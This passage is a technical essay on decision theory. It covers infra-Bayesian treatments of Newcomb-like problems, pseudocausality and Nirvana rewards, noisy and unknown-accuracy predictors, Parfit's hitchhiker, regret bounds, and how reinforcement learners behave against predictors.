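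For the other half, let *L*\* be the optimal loss for one round, and suppose the agent follows π\* in every round. Call a forecast harmful if it would give π\* a loss above *L*\* in a round. If the agent had no chance of contradicting a harmful forecast, every history that could occur would agree with both π\* and the forecast policy. By pseudocausality, the forecast policy would then be optimal, and the loss would be exactly *L*\*. So the agent has some chance of contradicting each harmful forecast. Since there are only finitely many forecasts, the probability that the agent does not contradict a harmful one is at most some α < 1.

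After *m* harmful forecasts, at most α^*m* of the probability is left, and the total loss can't exceed that. The loss also can't exceed what it would be if the agent lost 1 in each of the *m* harmful rounds and *L*\* in every other round. The first bound is close to 0 when *m* is large. When *m* is small and γ is near 1, the harmful rounds have little weight, so the second bound is close to *L*\*. The adversary therefore can't gain much in the long run by forecasting wrongly.

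The theorem does not cover a single round, and repetition can matter even when a wrong forecast is quite likely to fail. In the game with red and green lights, the contents of the box under each light depend on the forecast for the other light. The problem is pseudocausal, and the best policy is to one-box under both lights. Yet the adversary can forecast that an agent with this policy will one-box under red and two-box under green. Half the time the light is red, the box is empty and the agent gets nothing. The other half of the time the light is green and the agent would prove the forecast wrong, so that outcome vanishes. By my calculation, the worst-case loss is 0.5, the same as for the inferior policy of two-boxing only under green. With two rounds, one-boxing under both lights has a worst-case loss of about 0.25, because a second wrong forecast halves the surviving probability again,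 while two-boxing only under green still has a worst-case loss of at least 0.5.

### How the predictor's mistakes help

Adding error to the predictor fixes the full-box version. Suppose that when the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes on seeing the second one full, it still fills that box by mistake with probability *e*. A two-boxer then averages 1,000 + *e* × 1,000,000 dollars, so one-boxing on a full box remains the better policy if *e* is below 0.999.

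The problem is now pseudocausal. If the adversary forecasts both/both for an agent whose policy is both/one, the predictor still fills the box by mistake with probability *e*. The agent then takes one box, which contradicts the forecast. The agent can show that the forecast is wrong only when the predictor makes this mistake, which can happen in any round.

Suppose the agent follows both/one for *n* rounds and the adversary forecasts both/both in *k* of them. All *k* wrong forecasts go uncontradicted with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, and in that case the agent loses 0.999 in each of those rounds and 0.001 in each of the rest. The average loss per round is:

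(1 − *e*)^*k* × (0.999*k* + 0.001(*n* − *k*)) / *n*

A single contradiction removes the whole history, including the losses from earlier rounds, so the adversary risks all its gains with each further wrong forecast. The following figures are my own and give the adversary's best *k* when *e* is 0.01.

| Rounds | Wrong forecasts | Worst-case loss, both/one | Worst-case loss, both/both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
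| 1 | 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 1,000 | 98 | 0.037 | 0.989 |

The loss for both/both stays the same because the adversary can forecast that policy correctly in every round. In a single round the two policies tie, as they did with the perfect predictor. From the second round on, one-boxing on a full box is strictly better, but only slightly at first. Beyond 98,901 rounds, forecasting correctly every time is optimal for the adversary, and the loss falls to 0.001, the same as against the real predictor.

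The number of rounds the agent needs grows in proportion to 1/*e*. If the predictor errs once in 10,000 times instead of once in 100, the loss takes about 100,000 rounds to fall to 0.037. An IBDT agent therefore needs more rounds to reduce its loss with a very accurate predictor than with a mediocre one. One would expect the reverse from EDT, because greater accuracy only strengthens its case for one-boxing.

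The direction of the error also matters, because an error can make the problem pseudocausal only if it puts the agent in the situation that the prediction is about. Suppose the predictor never fills the box for an expected two-boxer but sometimes leaves it empty for an expected one-boxer. An agent wrongly forecast as both/both then never sees a full box, so it can't contradict the forecast, and the problem is still not pseudocausal.

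The error can also come from the agent's side. Appel and Kosoy describe an agent that forms an intention and then, with a small probability, explores by doing the opposite. The predictor knows when the agent will explore and adjusts the box to match. If it predicts that the agent will intend to take both boxes when the box is full, it fills the box in exploration rounds, because it expects the agent to end up taking only one. If the agent sees the full box and intends to take only one, the prediction of its intention was wrong. In the model, the agent goes to Nirvana because of this mismatch, even though it actually takes both boxes.

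### How large the imaginary reward has to be

In a single round with 1% error, the agent has some chance of exposing a wrong forecast, but the adversary makes the forecast anyway. Whether that chance is enough depends on the size of the reward for a contradiction.

Let *V* be the agent's expected reward when the forecast is correct, and let *W*, which is lower, be its reward when the forecast is wrong and nothing contradicts it. A contradiction occurs with probability *p* and is worth *N*. The adversary prefers to forecast correctly if *pN* + (1 − *p*)*W* is at least *V*, which means:

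*p* ≥ (*V* − *W*) / (*N* − *W*)

If *N* is infinite, any probability *p* above zero is enough, however late the contradiction comes. If *N* is 1, the largest ordinary reward, *p* must be large whenever a misprediction does much damage. In the noisy full-box problem, *V* is 0.999 and *W* is 0.001, so a single round requires a *p* of about 0.999. The agent's *p* is only 0.01, so *N* would have to be about 100.

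Timing matters too if Nirvana pays a reward of 1 in each round *from the contradiction onwards*. A contradiction after *t* rounds is then worth γ^*t* at the start, since the agent gets only *W* in each round until then. The condition becomes:

*p* × γ^*t* ≥ (*V* − *W*) / (1 − *W*)

Suppose a correct forecast is worth 0.6 per round and a wrong one 0.2, so that the right-hand side is 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, a contradiction has to come within 68 rounds if it is certain to happen, and within 46 if it happens with probability 0.8. The version with vanishing probability lies between the discounted version and infinite reward. It removes the whole history however late the contradiction comes, so *p* has to be large but *t* doesn't matter.

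Appel illustrates the difficulty with the Egyptian god Anubis, who judges an agent after its death. Anubis predicts what the agent would do in a very improbable situation in the afterlife, and uses that prediction to decide whether the agent goes there or a monster eats it. If the prediction is wrong, the agent loses nearly everything. Even if it still has a tiny chance of reaching that situation, the chance of a reward of 1 doesn't make up for the loss.

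There are two remedies. One is to consider only problems in which a forecast about an improbable situation has a correspondingly small effect. The other is to shrink the ordinary rewards, so that even a slight chance of Nirvana outweighs the damage. Appel combines them in a condition called *x-pseudocausality*, where *x* is a number between 0 and 1. For problems that assign one probability distribution to each policy, it requires that:

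chance of contradicting the wrong forecast ≥ *x* × distance between the results of the wrong and the correct forecast

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. If the condition holds and every ordinary reward lies between 0 and *x*, allowing wrong forecasts does not change the worst-case value of any policy. In the noisy full-box problem, the smallest chance that a harmful forecast is contradicted is 0.01 and the distance is 1, so *x* is 0.01. Ordinary rewards must therefore be at most a hundredth of Nirvana, which agrees with the figure of about 100 for *N*.

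Infinite reward covers the most problems, but it gives the agent a dangerous incentive to surprise itself. If the agent gives weight 0.1 to a hypothesis under which it never launches nuclear weapons, launching is worth 0.1 times infinity, and no other hypothesis can outweigh that. Infinite reward also complicates the update rule, because an excluded branch that contains any Nirvana would make the offset infinite. Appel therefore came to prefer the finite version, which handles fewer problems but lets the agent weigh the credit for a contradiction against ordinary results.

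Even infinite reward does not handle forecasts that depend on the agent's behaviour for all time. Appel and Kosoy require that changes to a policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. This allows a predictor that fills the box only if it expects the agent to one-box for the next 100 rounds, but rules out one that fills it only if it expects the agent to one-box forever. They need this requirement to prove that an optimal policy exists. It also seems reasonable because an agent could never finish showing that it satisfies a condition on its infinite future.

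### Four kinds of hypothesis

Appel and Kosoy sort hypotheses by how the agent's policy can affect what happens. A *causal* hypothesis is one that a set of ordinary environments could produce. Each environment specifies an observation, possibly Nirvana, after every act. The policy affects what happens only through the acts the agent performs.

A *pseudocausal* hypothesis can be pictured as a set of probability distributions over histories, fixed in advance. The agent's acts matter because they contradict some of these histories. Formally, if a distribution is possible under policy π, and another policy π′ agrees with every history that has positive probability in it, then the distribution is also possible under π′. An *acausal* hypothesis lacks this restriction and may assign any set of distributions to each policy, as if the world had direct access to the policy.

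In the full-box problem, the history "the box is empty and the agent takes both" is possible under the policy both/both. The policy both/one also takes both when the box is empty, so a pseudocausal hypothesis must allow this history under both/one too. But the predictor fills the box for an agent with the policy both/one, so the history never occurs under that policy. The problem is therefore acausal, and representing it in pseudocausal form adds the bad outcome that limits IBDT to $1,000.

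This condition is stricter than the 2025 definition, which requires only that the optimal policy remain optimal. By my reading, the empty-box version meets that definition but not this condition. If the adversary forecasts one/one for an agent whose policy is both/one, the box is full, the agent takes one box and nothing contradicts the forecast. The mistaken forecast gives the agent a million instead of a thousand. An agent that considers only the worst case ignores this gain, so the recommended policy doesn't change.

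Adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal hypothesis into an equivalent causal one, and removing Nirvana turns it back. This is why IBDT can represent counterfactual mugging with ordinary environments. For acausal hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy need a fourth kind, the *surcausal* hypothesis, which is a causal hypothesis in which an outcome can have probability zero and still be labelled "possible".

The label comes from letting the predictor's error rate shrink toward zero. With infinite Nirvana and any error rate above zero, an agent wrongly forecast as a two-boxer has an infinite expected reward. At an error rate of exactly zero, its reward drops to $1,000. Treating the full box as still possible, with an infinitesimal probability (above zero but smaller than any positive real number), removes this jump. An infinite reward is still infinite at that probability, so the adversary avoids the wrong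 forecast. This works only if Nirvana is infinite, because a finite reward at an infinitesimal probability adds nothing to the expected reward.

| Hypothesis | How the policy can affect what happens | Can it express the full-box problem with a perfect predictor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | through the acts the agent performs | no |
| Pseudocausal | by contradicting some fixed histories | no |
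| Acausal | in any way | yes |
| Surcausal | through acts, with outcomes of infinitesimal probability | yes |

A worst-case agent can also use an acausal hypothesis without translating it into a set of environments. It then assigns both/one a loss of 0.001 and both/both a loss of 0.999, because it evaluates each policy together with the forecast for that policy. The failure in the full-box problem therefore comes from describing the predictor as a set of environments that can't see the agent's policy, not from the worst-case rule.

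The reason for using such a description is practical. A causal or pseudocausal hypothesis can unfold one step at a time, with a state and an act determining what may come next, as most reinforcement learning algorithms require. With an acausal hypothesis, the agent also has to condition the starting state on its entire policy before anything happens. Appel thinks the restricted form is more likely to lead to a workable algorithm.

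### Parfit's hitchhiker

The same difficulty appears in a well-known problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hitchhiker is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take them to the city only if the driver predicts that they will pay on arrival. Once in the city, the hitchhiker has nothing to gain by paying. Paying makes the good situation, being in the city, slightly worse, but the hitchhiker has to pay for that situation to arise.

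Appel works through a version with a 99% accurate driver. Dying in the desert is worth 0, surviving without paying is worth 0.5, and surviving and paying is worth 0.4. A hitchhiker who would pay reaches the city with probability 0.99, so paying has an expected value of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. One who would refuse reaches it only if the driver errs, so refusing has an expected value of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

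Under an acausal hypothesis that contains these two values, paying is the better policy, and it remains so after the infra-Bayesian update on the hitchhiker's arrival. The offsets are all 0 because the hitchhiker dies in the excluded branch. But before rescaling, the update keeps the probability of having reached the city, which is 0.99 for a hitchhiker who would pay and 0.01 for one who wouldn't. A separate Bayesian update for each policy would remove those probabilities, leaving 0.4 for paying and 0.5 for not paying.

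In causal form, the values depend on the reward for a contradiction, *N*.

| | Forecast: pays | Forecast: refuses | Worst case, *N* = 1 | Worst case, *N* = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hitchhiker pays | 0.396 | 0.01 × *N* | 0.01 | 0.396 |
| Hitchhiker refuses | 0.99 × *N* | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

With *N* at 100, the calculation gives the correct values. With *N* at 1, the hitchhiker still pays, but only because 0.01 happens to exceed 0.005. The 0.01 is credit for showing that the driver was wrong, not for surviving.

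Appel warns that small changes to such a problem can produce the wrong decision. Suppose the hitchhiker can also refuse the lift and walk, with a 3% chance of surviving without paying. Walking is worth 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. An agent that uses an *N* of 1 prefers this to the 0.01 from paying, so it walks and faces a 97% chance of death when it could have had a 99% chance of rescue.

If the driver is perfect, a hitchhiker wrongly forecast to refuse never reaches the city, and no value of *N* helps, even an infinite one. Without the option of walking, paying and refusing both have a worst case of 0, so the agent has no reason to choose one over the other.

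### Whether these problems are fair

Kosoy has argued that an agent should not be expected to succeed in problems that are not pseudocausal. The argument follows from the purpose of the theory, which adamShimi describes as groundwork for a theory of learning. A learner drops the hypotheses that its observations rule out. An agent might, for example, be disposed to take both boxes if it sees a full one. The hypothesis that it is playing the full-box game with a perfect predictor then implies that it will never see a full box. If it does see one, it should conclude that the hypothesis is false and act on the others. A critic who wants it to one-box at that moment is asking it to keep following a hypothesis that its observation has ruled out.

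A very small error rate changes this, because the full box is then improbable rather than impossible, and the agent can see it and still believe the hypothesis. Kosoy accepts that an agent should partly give up ordinary Bayesian updating to keep to its plans, as in counterfactual mugging, but would not extend this to observations that the agent's own assumptions rule out.

Kosoy proposes that pseudocausality should be part of the test for which problems count when judging a decision theory. Calling a problem unfair because a theory fails at it may seem suspicious, but Kosoy argues that every decision theory needs some such limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed a predecessor of functional decision theory, gives the example of an agent that picks whichever option comes first alphabetically. Someone could design problems that reward this habit, but nobody would conclude that rational agents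 choose alphabetically.

One critic replied that a good learning agent should find a way to solve these problems despite the difficulty. The same critic took the full-box failure as evidence that the treatment of predictors returns only the assumptions put into it. Kosoy suspected that a theorem would show the task to be impossible, but did not state or prove one. (Kosoy later conceded that pseudocausality is not quite the right test for infra-Bayesian physicalism, a variant of the theory that one-boxes in the repeated full-box game.)

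I think the argument from learning is weaker for this game than Kosoy suggests. Suppose the agent picks one of the four policies at random before each round, and the predictor forecasts the policy it picked. After a few rounds the agent will notice that it gets a million whenever it was ready to one-box on a full box. It can learn this by comparing how the policies have done, without having to act on a refuted hypothesis. But the number of policies grows quickly, reaching 1,048,576 with 20 possible observations and two acts, and Kosoy is right that blind trial and error over policies misses the point of a theory meant to exploit regularities in the world.

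The comparison with alphabetical choice also supports a weaker limit than the one Kosoy draws. In a problem that rewards alphabetical choice, the payoff depends on how the agent reaches its decision. A test could exclude such problems and still admit the full-box game, where the payoff depends only on what the agent would do, as in every other problem considered here. Kosoy allows that there may be room for a condition between pseudocausality and this weaker kind of test.

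Pseudocausality is also a poor guide to which problems the agent will find hard in practice. If a predictor fills the box by mistake once in a million rounds, the problem is pseudocausal, but after 1,000 rounds the worst-case loss is still 0.998 for one-boxing on a full box, against 0.999 for two-boxing. A hitchhiker with a 99% accurate driver also faces a pseudocausal problem, but may meet only one driver. In both cases the theorem's guarantee holds in the limit, but the agent has to choose long before then.

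## Predictors whose error rate is unknown

The hitchhiker knew that the driver was right 99% of the time, but an agent often has only a track record, which may not apply to it. A predictor that has been right about 90% of people could be wrong about everyone in some unusual tenth of the population. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that an agent may suspect it belongs to such a group. The agent might then commit only to a range for the predictor's accuracy.

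### Errors and contradictions

IBDT keeps the predictor's possible errors, with their probabilities, in the set. It removes only contradictions, where the agent departs from the policy an environment was built for, as in *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism*.

Suppose the opaque box holds $10 or nothing and the clear box holds $1. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) works through this game with a predictor that is right 80% of the time. The calculation starts with equal probabilities for the four combinations of forecast and choice, then gives the matching combinations four times the weight of the others. One-boxing is worth 0.8 × 10 = $8, and by the same method two-boxing is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 11 = $3. An agent that treated the predictor's errors as contradictions would credit itself with the best possible result of $11 whenever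 the predictor erred. It would then value one-boxing at $10.20, more than the $10 it could get with a perfect predictor.

If the error rate is unknown, the set contains an environment for each combination of policy and possible error rate. The adversary can choose the least favourable rate, but it still gains nothing from a contradiction.

### Unequal hit rates

If the predictor's hit rate is *q*₁ for one-boxers and *q*₂ for two-boxers, one-boxing is now worth 10*q*₁ and two-boxing 1 + 10(1 − *q*₂), so one-boxing is better when:

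*q*₁ + *q*₂ > 1.1

For fixed prizes, whether one-boxing has the higher expected value depends only on the sum of the predictor's accuracy rates for one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor recognises every two-boxer but only 15% of one-boxers, a one-boxer usually finds an empty box, yet one-boxing is worth $1.50 on average and two-boxing $1.

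Neal describes how a predictor could have different accuracy rates for one-boxers and two-boxers without exotic technology. Suppose 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each group is right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. It can make the two rates equal by sometimes forecasting one-boxing for members of the first group, but then neither rate can exceed 77%.

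Neal also discusses an experiment from 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 subjects that a program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of one-boxers had found 250 points in the uncertain box, compared with 17% of two-boxers. The other box held 20 points. The hit rates were therefore 0.92 and 0.83, well above the required sum of 1.08 for these prizes, and 65% of the subjects took one box. The program didn't exist, but a simple rule that Shafir and Tversky found afterwards would have been right about 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. (They tested the rule on the same answers they had used to find it, so it would probably do worse with new subjects.)

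Hit rates measured in a population may not describe how one agent's policy affects the contents of the box. Suppose a predictor looks only at people's age and education. An agent then can't change its chance of a full box by changing its policy. If that chance is *f*, the predictor's hit rate is *f* if the agent one-boxes and 1 − *f* if it two-boxes. These add up to 1, so the agent should take both boxes. Neal also recommends two-boxing against such a predictor, but on causal grounds.

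### Accuracy as a range

Now suppose the accuracy *q* is the same for both choices and lies anywhere from *a* to *b*. The derivation below is my own, but it uses the payoffs and the predictor from a simulation by Aryal and colleagues, in which the agent knew the accuracy.

The agent's policy is to one-box with probability *p*. The predictor reads this policy but can't foresee the act. It behaves as if it drew an act at random from the policy and then reported the result correctly with probability *q*. It therefore forecasts one-boxing with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which equals *p*(2*q* − 1) + 1 − *q*. The agent gets the $10 with this probability and the $1 whenever it takes both boxes, so the policy is worth:

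10(*p*(2*q* − 1) + 1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*

Rearranging gives 11(1 − *p*) + 10*q*(2*p* − 1). If *p* is above 1/2, a more accurate predictor helps the agent, so the worst case is *q* = *a*. If *p* is below 1/2, a more accurate predictor hurts the agent, so the worst case is *q* = *b*. If *p* is exactly 1/2, the *q* term is zero, so the policy is worth $5.50 at any accuracy.

The value can also be written as 11 − 10*q* + *p*(20*q* − 11), which rises with *p* when *q* is above 0.55 and falls when *q* is below it. This leaves three cases:

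- If *a* is above 0.55, the worst-case value rises all the way to *p* = 1. The agent one-boxes and is guaranteed 10*a*.
- If *b* is below 0.55, the worst-case value falls all the way from *p* = 0. The agent two-boxes and is guaranteed 11 − 10*b*.
- If 0.55 lies between *a* and *b*, the worst-case value rises until *p* reaches 1/2 and then falls. The agent tosses a fair coin and is guaranteed $5.50.

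No policy can guarantee more than $5.50 in the third case, because every policy is worth exactly that when *q* is 0.55.

The following table gives the values for a range from 0.4 to 0.9.

| Policy | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.55 | *q* = 0.9 | Worst case | Average, uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | $4.00 | $5.50 | $9.00 | $4.00 | $6.50 |
| Toss a fair coin | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
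| Two-box | $7.00 | $5.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.50 |

A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range has an average *q* of 0.65 and takes one box. It expects $1 more than the worst-case agent and does better in 70% of the range, but it gets only $4 on average if the accuracy is 0.4. The two methods sometimes agree. In another test by Aryal and colleagues, one option paid off with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst-case rule and a uniform prior both favored the second option, which is better at both ends of its range.

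Hedging can be very expensive with the usual prizes, for which the threshold is 0.5005. If the accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, one-boxing guarantees an expected $500,000 and tossing a coin guarantees an expected $500,500. The agent therefore tosses the coin, which gains $500 in the worst case but gives up $399,500 if the accuracy is 0.9. I find that hard to defend, but the result depends on the agent having no other hypothesis. One-boxing has the higher value if the agent gives more than 0.25% weight to the hypothesis that the accuracy is uniformly distributed over the range. With the smaller prizes and a range from 0.4 to 0.9, that weight would have to exceed 60%.

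### What the hedge relies on

The coin works as a hedge because a single unknown rate applies to both choices. A low rate that hurts one-boxers helps two-boxers by the same amount. If the two hit rates can vary separately between 0.4 and 0.9, the adversary sets *q*₁ to 0.4 and *q*₂ to 0.9. The policy is then worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the agent should always one-box. If both rates can be anything from 0 to 1, one-boxing guarantees nothing and two-boxing guarantees $1, so the agent takes both boxes. It does the same when the only possibilities in its set are that the box is full regardless of its policy and that the box is empty regardless of its policy.

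The hedge also fails if the predictor punishes randomising, as in Nozick's original version, where the opaque box stays empty if the agent decides by chance. If the predictor can always detect this, a coin toss is worth only $0.50. One-boxing is worth 10*a* and two-boxing 11 − 10*b*, so the agent one-boxes when *a* + *b* exceeds 1.1. For the range from 0.4 to 0.9 the sum is 1.3, so the agent one-boxes, with an expected payoff of at least $4. Neal considers Nozick's rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

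A predictor might instead forecast the act itself, including the result of the coin toss. This is possible if the "coin" is, say, whether the digits of the agent's phone number have an even sum, which seems random to an agent that hasn't added them up. The chance of a full box is still *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so the average values don't change and the coin still guarantees an average of $5.50. Only the relation between the box's contents and the act changes. An agent that tosses a coin gets $0, $1, $10 or $11 with equal probability if the predictor forecasts policies perfectly, but only $1 or $10 if it forecasts acts perfectly.

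The agent also has to follow the coin after seeing how it lands. Suppose the plan is to take one box on heads and both on tails, and the predictor forecasts acts with an accuracy *q* between 0.4 and 0.9. If the agent sees tails and ignores the other branch, two-boxing guarantees it only $2 and one-boxing guarantees $4. It therefore takes one box, so its guarantee before the toss was only $4. The infra-Bayesian update prevents this by storing the value of the heads branch, 0.5 × 10*q* = 5*q*. Two-boxing on tails then has a total value of 0.5(11 − 10*q*) + 5*q* = 5.5 at every accuracy, while one-boxing has a total value of 10*q*, which may be only 4.

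The calculation changes more if the predictor can't foresee the coin and forecasts the more likely act. In Neal's example, half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time, but a participant who has settled on 0.8 knows that the box is full however the coin lands. If the predictor identifies the more likely act with probability *q*, one-boxing with any probability *p* above 1/2 is worth 10*q* + 1 − *p* dollars. The best such choice is to one-box slightly more than half the time, which guarantees almost $4.50 when *q* may be as low as 0.4. A fair coin still guarantees $5.50 if the predictor breaks ties with a fair coin of its own, but not if it treats a tie as two-boxing.

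A little randomising can raise an agent's expected winnings even when the predictor is very good. Neal considers a predictor that simulates the agent three times, with each simulation making its own random choice, and predicts whichever choice the majority make. If the agent two-boxes only rarely, the majority will almost always one-box. With the usual prizes, the best policy is to one-box with a probability of about 0.99983, but this gains only eight cents on average over always one-boxing.

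### When the rate can be learned

If the game repeats and the predictor's accuracy stays the same, the agent can estimate that accuracy. An agent that one-boxes finds the box full with frequency *q*. If *q* is 0.65, the standard error after 100 rounds is about 0.048, so the estimate will typically be about two standard errors above the break-even value of 0.55. One-boxing for these 100 rounds costs at most $150 on average compared with tossing a coin, when *q* is 0.4. If *q* is 0.9, the agent then gains an average of $3.50 over tossing a coin in every later round.

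An agent that hedges against a predictor of policies learns nothing about *q* from the contents of the box, because the box is full half the time whatever the predictor's accuracy. The agent can learn more from a predictor of acts, because each round shows whether the predictor was right about what the agent did.

The worst-case rule doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to experiment. Suppose the agent's only hypothesis is the set of all fixed rates from 0.4 to 0.9. Every plan averages $5.50 a round if the rate is 0.55, so no plan can guarantee more, and tossing a coin forever guarantees that much. To benefit from learning, the agent should treat the possible rates as separate hypotheses with prior weights and update those weights as a Bayesian would.

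If the error rate can change every round, a predictor's good record may not show how reliable its next forecast will be. Aryal and colleagues make this point about their two options, whose probabilities could change at every step. Their agent keeps choosing the second option even if the first has been paying more, because whatever controls the payoffs might be luring it into switching. Kosoy's thesis covers an intermediate case in which each option has a fixed but unknown credal set, and an adversary picks a distribution from it every round. In a game with a predictor, the agent might learn that the accuracy always stays between 0.6 and 0.7. It could then one-box for a guaranteed $6 without knowing the next round's exact accuracy.

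### What the predictor knows beyond the agent

In Hoang's version of the problem, the chance of a full box equals the predictor's estimated probability that the agent will one-box, so the hit rates depend on what the predictor knows. The agent doesn't know this estimate, but it believes that the predictor has the same prior, all of the agent's data, and perhaps more.

Let *c* be the agent's own probability that it will one-box, and let *v* be the variance of the predictor's estimate, as the agent sees it. The estimate must average *c*, since the agent would adopt the better-informed estimate if it heard it. For any given estimate *e*, the agent one-boxes with probability *e* and the box is full with probability *e*, independently. The probability of both is therefore the average of *e*², which is *c*² + *v*. Dividing by *c* gives the chance of a full box given one-boxing, *c* + *v*/*c*. A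 similar calculation for two-boxing gives *c* − *v*/(1 − *c*). With a small prize *r* and a large prize *R*, one-boxing is at least as good when:

*r*/*R* ≤ *v* / (*c*(1 − *c*))

The right-hand side equals *q*₁ + *q*₂ − 1, so this is the rule for unequal hit rates, with the rates now derived from what the predictor knows.

Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or two, and expects the predictor's estimate to be either 0.8 or 0.2. The variance is 0.09 and the right-hand side is 0.36, well above the threshold of 0.1 for prizes of $10 and $1. One-boxing is worth $6.80 and two-boxing $4.20. If the agent instead expects an estimate of 0.6 or 0.4, the right-hand side falls to 0.04, and two-boxing is worth $5.80 and one-boxing $5.20. Hoang proves that giving the predictor more data can't reduce the variance, so it can't weaken the case for one-boxing.

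An agent's own information can stop her choice from being evidence about the prediction. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes. She can therefore infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, and her choice tells her nothing more about it. EDT then recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

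Hoang's theorem doesn't cover cases in which the agent and the predictor each have data that the other lacks. Hoang expects the same pattern in these cases but doesn't prove it. Such cases are probably typical, because an agent keeps thinking after the predictor makes its forecast. By the time the agent chooses, it knows how its deliberation went, which the predictor could know only by foreseeing that deliberation.

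## Learning to face a predictor: guarantees and tests

In most of the problems so far, the agent knows that it faces a predictor and roughly how the predictor works. A learning agent starts without that knowledge and has to discover from its rewards that a box's contents depend on what the agent is disposed to do.

### Kosoy's test for a decision theory

CDT and EDT start from a finished description of the problem, so Kosoy proposes a different test, in which an agent plays a repeated Newcomb-like game without being told the rules. The agent passes if its average reward approaches the best that any policy could get. The same game need not repeat, as long as the agent accumulates enough information to be confident about what kind of game it is in.

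This test reveals little about an agent that meets a predictor only once, like Parfit's hitchhiker. It also fails to separate the theories if the predictor bases its forecasts only on the agent's earlier choices, because one-boxing then causes later boxes to be full, which gives even CDT a reason to one-box.

### Regret against a set of environments

Learning theorists measure success by *regret*, the gap between what the agent obtained and what the best policy would have. An agent learns a list of environments if its average regret per round approaches zero in each of them. If total regret over *T* rounds grows in proportion to √*T*, the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so playing a hundred times as many rounds divides it by ten.

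Some lists of environments are impossible to learn. Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two environments in which the first act determines all later losses. In one, act X leads to the lowest possible loss forever and the alternative leads to the highest. In the other, the consequences are reversed, so no policy has low regret in both. Learning theorists call such irrevocable acts *traps*, and neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of how to handle them. The guarantees below apply only to settings without traps, usually ones where time is divided into episodes that each start afresh.

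With a set of environments, the agent can't expect to match the best policy for the true one, because the environment may change its behaviour every round. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, therefore compare the agent with what it could have guaranteed. Let *M* be a hypothesis that gives each act a set of probability distributions over results, and let *V*(*M*) be the highest expected reward per round that any act guarantees. The regret against *M* is the maximum, over all environments consistent with *M*, of:

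*T* × *V*(*M*) − the agent's expected total reward

The environment may pick a different member of the set each round and may react to everything that has happened.

In the earlier example, the first option pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The second option guarantees an expected payoff of at least 0.4 a round, so an agent that always chooses it expects at least 400 over 1,000 rounds and has no regret against this hypothesis. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4, the first option would have had an expected total of 700, and the agent's ordinary regret is 300.

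Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the second option always gives the reward with a probability of at least 0.6, then "at least 0.4" and "at least 0.6" are both true, and an agent with low regret against both must average nearly 0.6. The agent can therefore exploit a favourable regularity, as long as one of its hypotheses describes it.

Regret against the guaranteed value is a more lenient standard than regret against the best policy in hindsight, but the stricter standard can be too hard to meet. In 2020 Tian and colleagues constructed a family of problems with an adversary in which regret against the best policy in hindsight grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Their result does not apply to the more lenient standard.

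### What ordinary learners settle on

A self-driving car could compare careful and aggressive driving by picking one at random each morning. Other drivers don't know which it has picked, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving may look better because it prevents accidents. But once many such cars always drive carefully, people learn to cut them off, and the advantage shrinks. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to introduce a general problem for reinforcement learners.

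One model of learning to face a predictor uses *value-based* learners, which estimate the reward from each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. Rewards in this model can depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it chooses its acts. The predictor knows these probabilities but not which act the agent will draw.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has a clear box worth 5 and an opaque box worth 10 or nothing. If the agent one-boxes with probability *x*, the opaque box is full with probability *x*. One-boxing then yields 10*x* on average and two-boxing yields 10*x* + 5. The policy as a whole yields:

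*x* × 10*x* + (1 − *x*) × (10*x* + 5) = 5 + 5*x*

The best policy is to one-box every time, which yields 10. But a learner that one-boxes in 90% of rounds and tries two-boxing in the rest finds that one-boxing averages 9 and two-boxing 14, so it switches to two-boxing most of the time. Once it one-boxes in only 10% of rounds, the averages are 1 and 6, and two-boxing still looks better by 5. The agent's overall average has fallen from 9.5 to 5.5. The agent can't tell from its estimates that the switch emptied the box, because it compares acts only under its current policy.

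Bell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every act it might choose has the highest expected reward when the predictor expects that policy. If a learner's choices become greedy in the limit, and its estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges, then its policy can converge only to a ratifiable one. In this version of Newcomb's problem, that means always two-boxing. The theorem doesn't cover a learner that stops exploring, which can settle on one-boxing, but only because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more.

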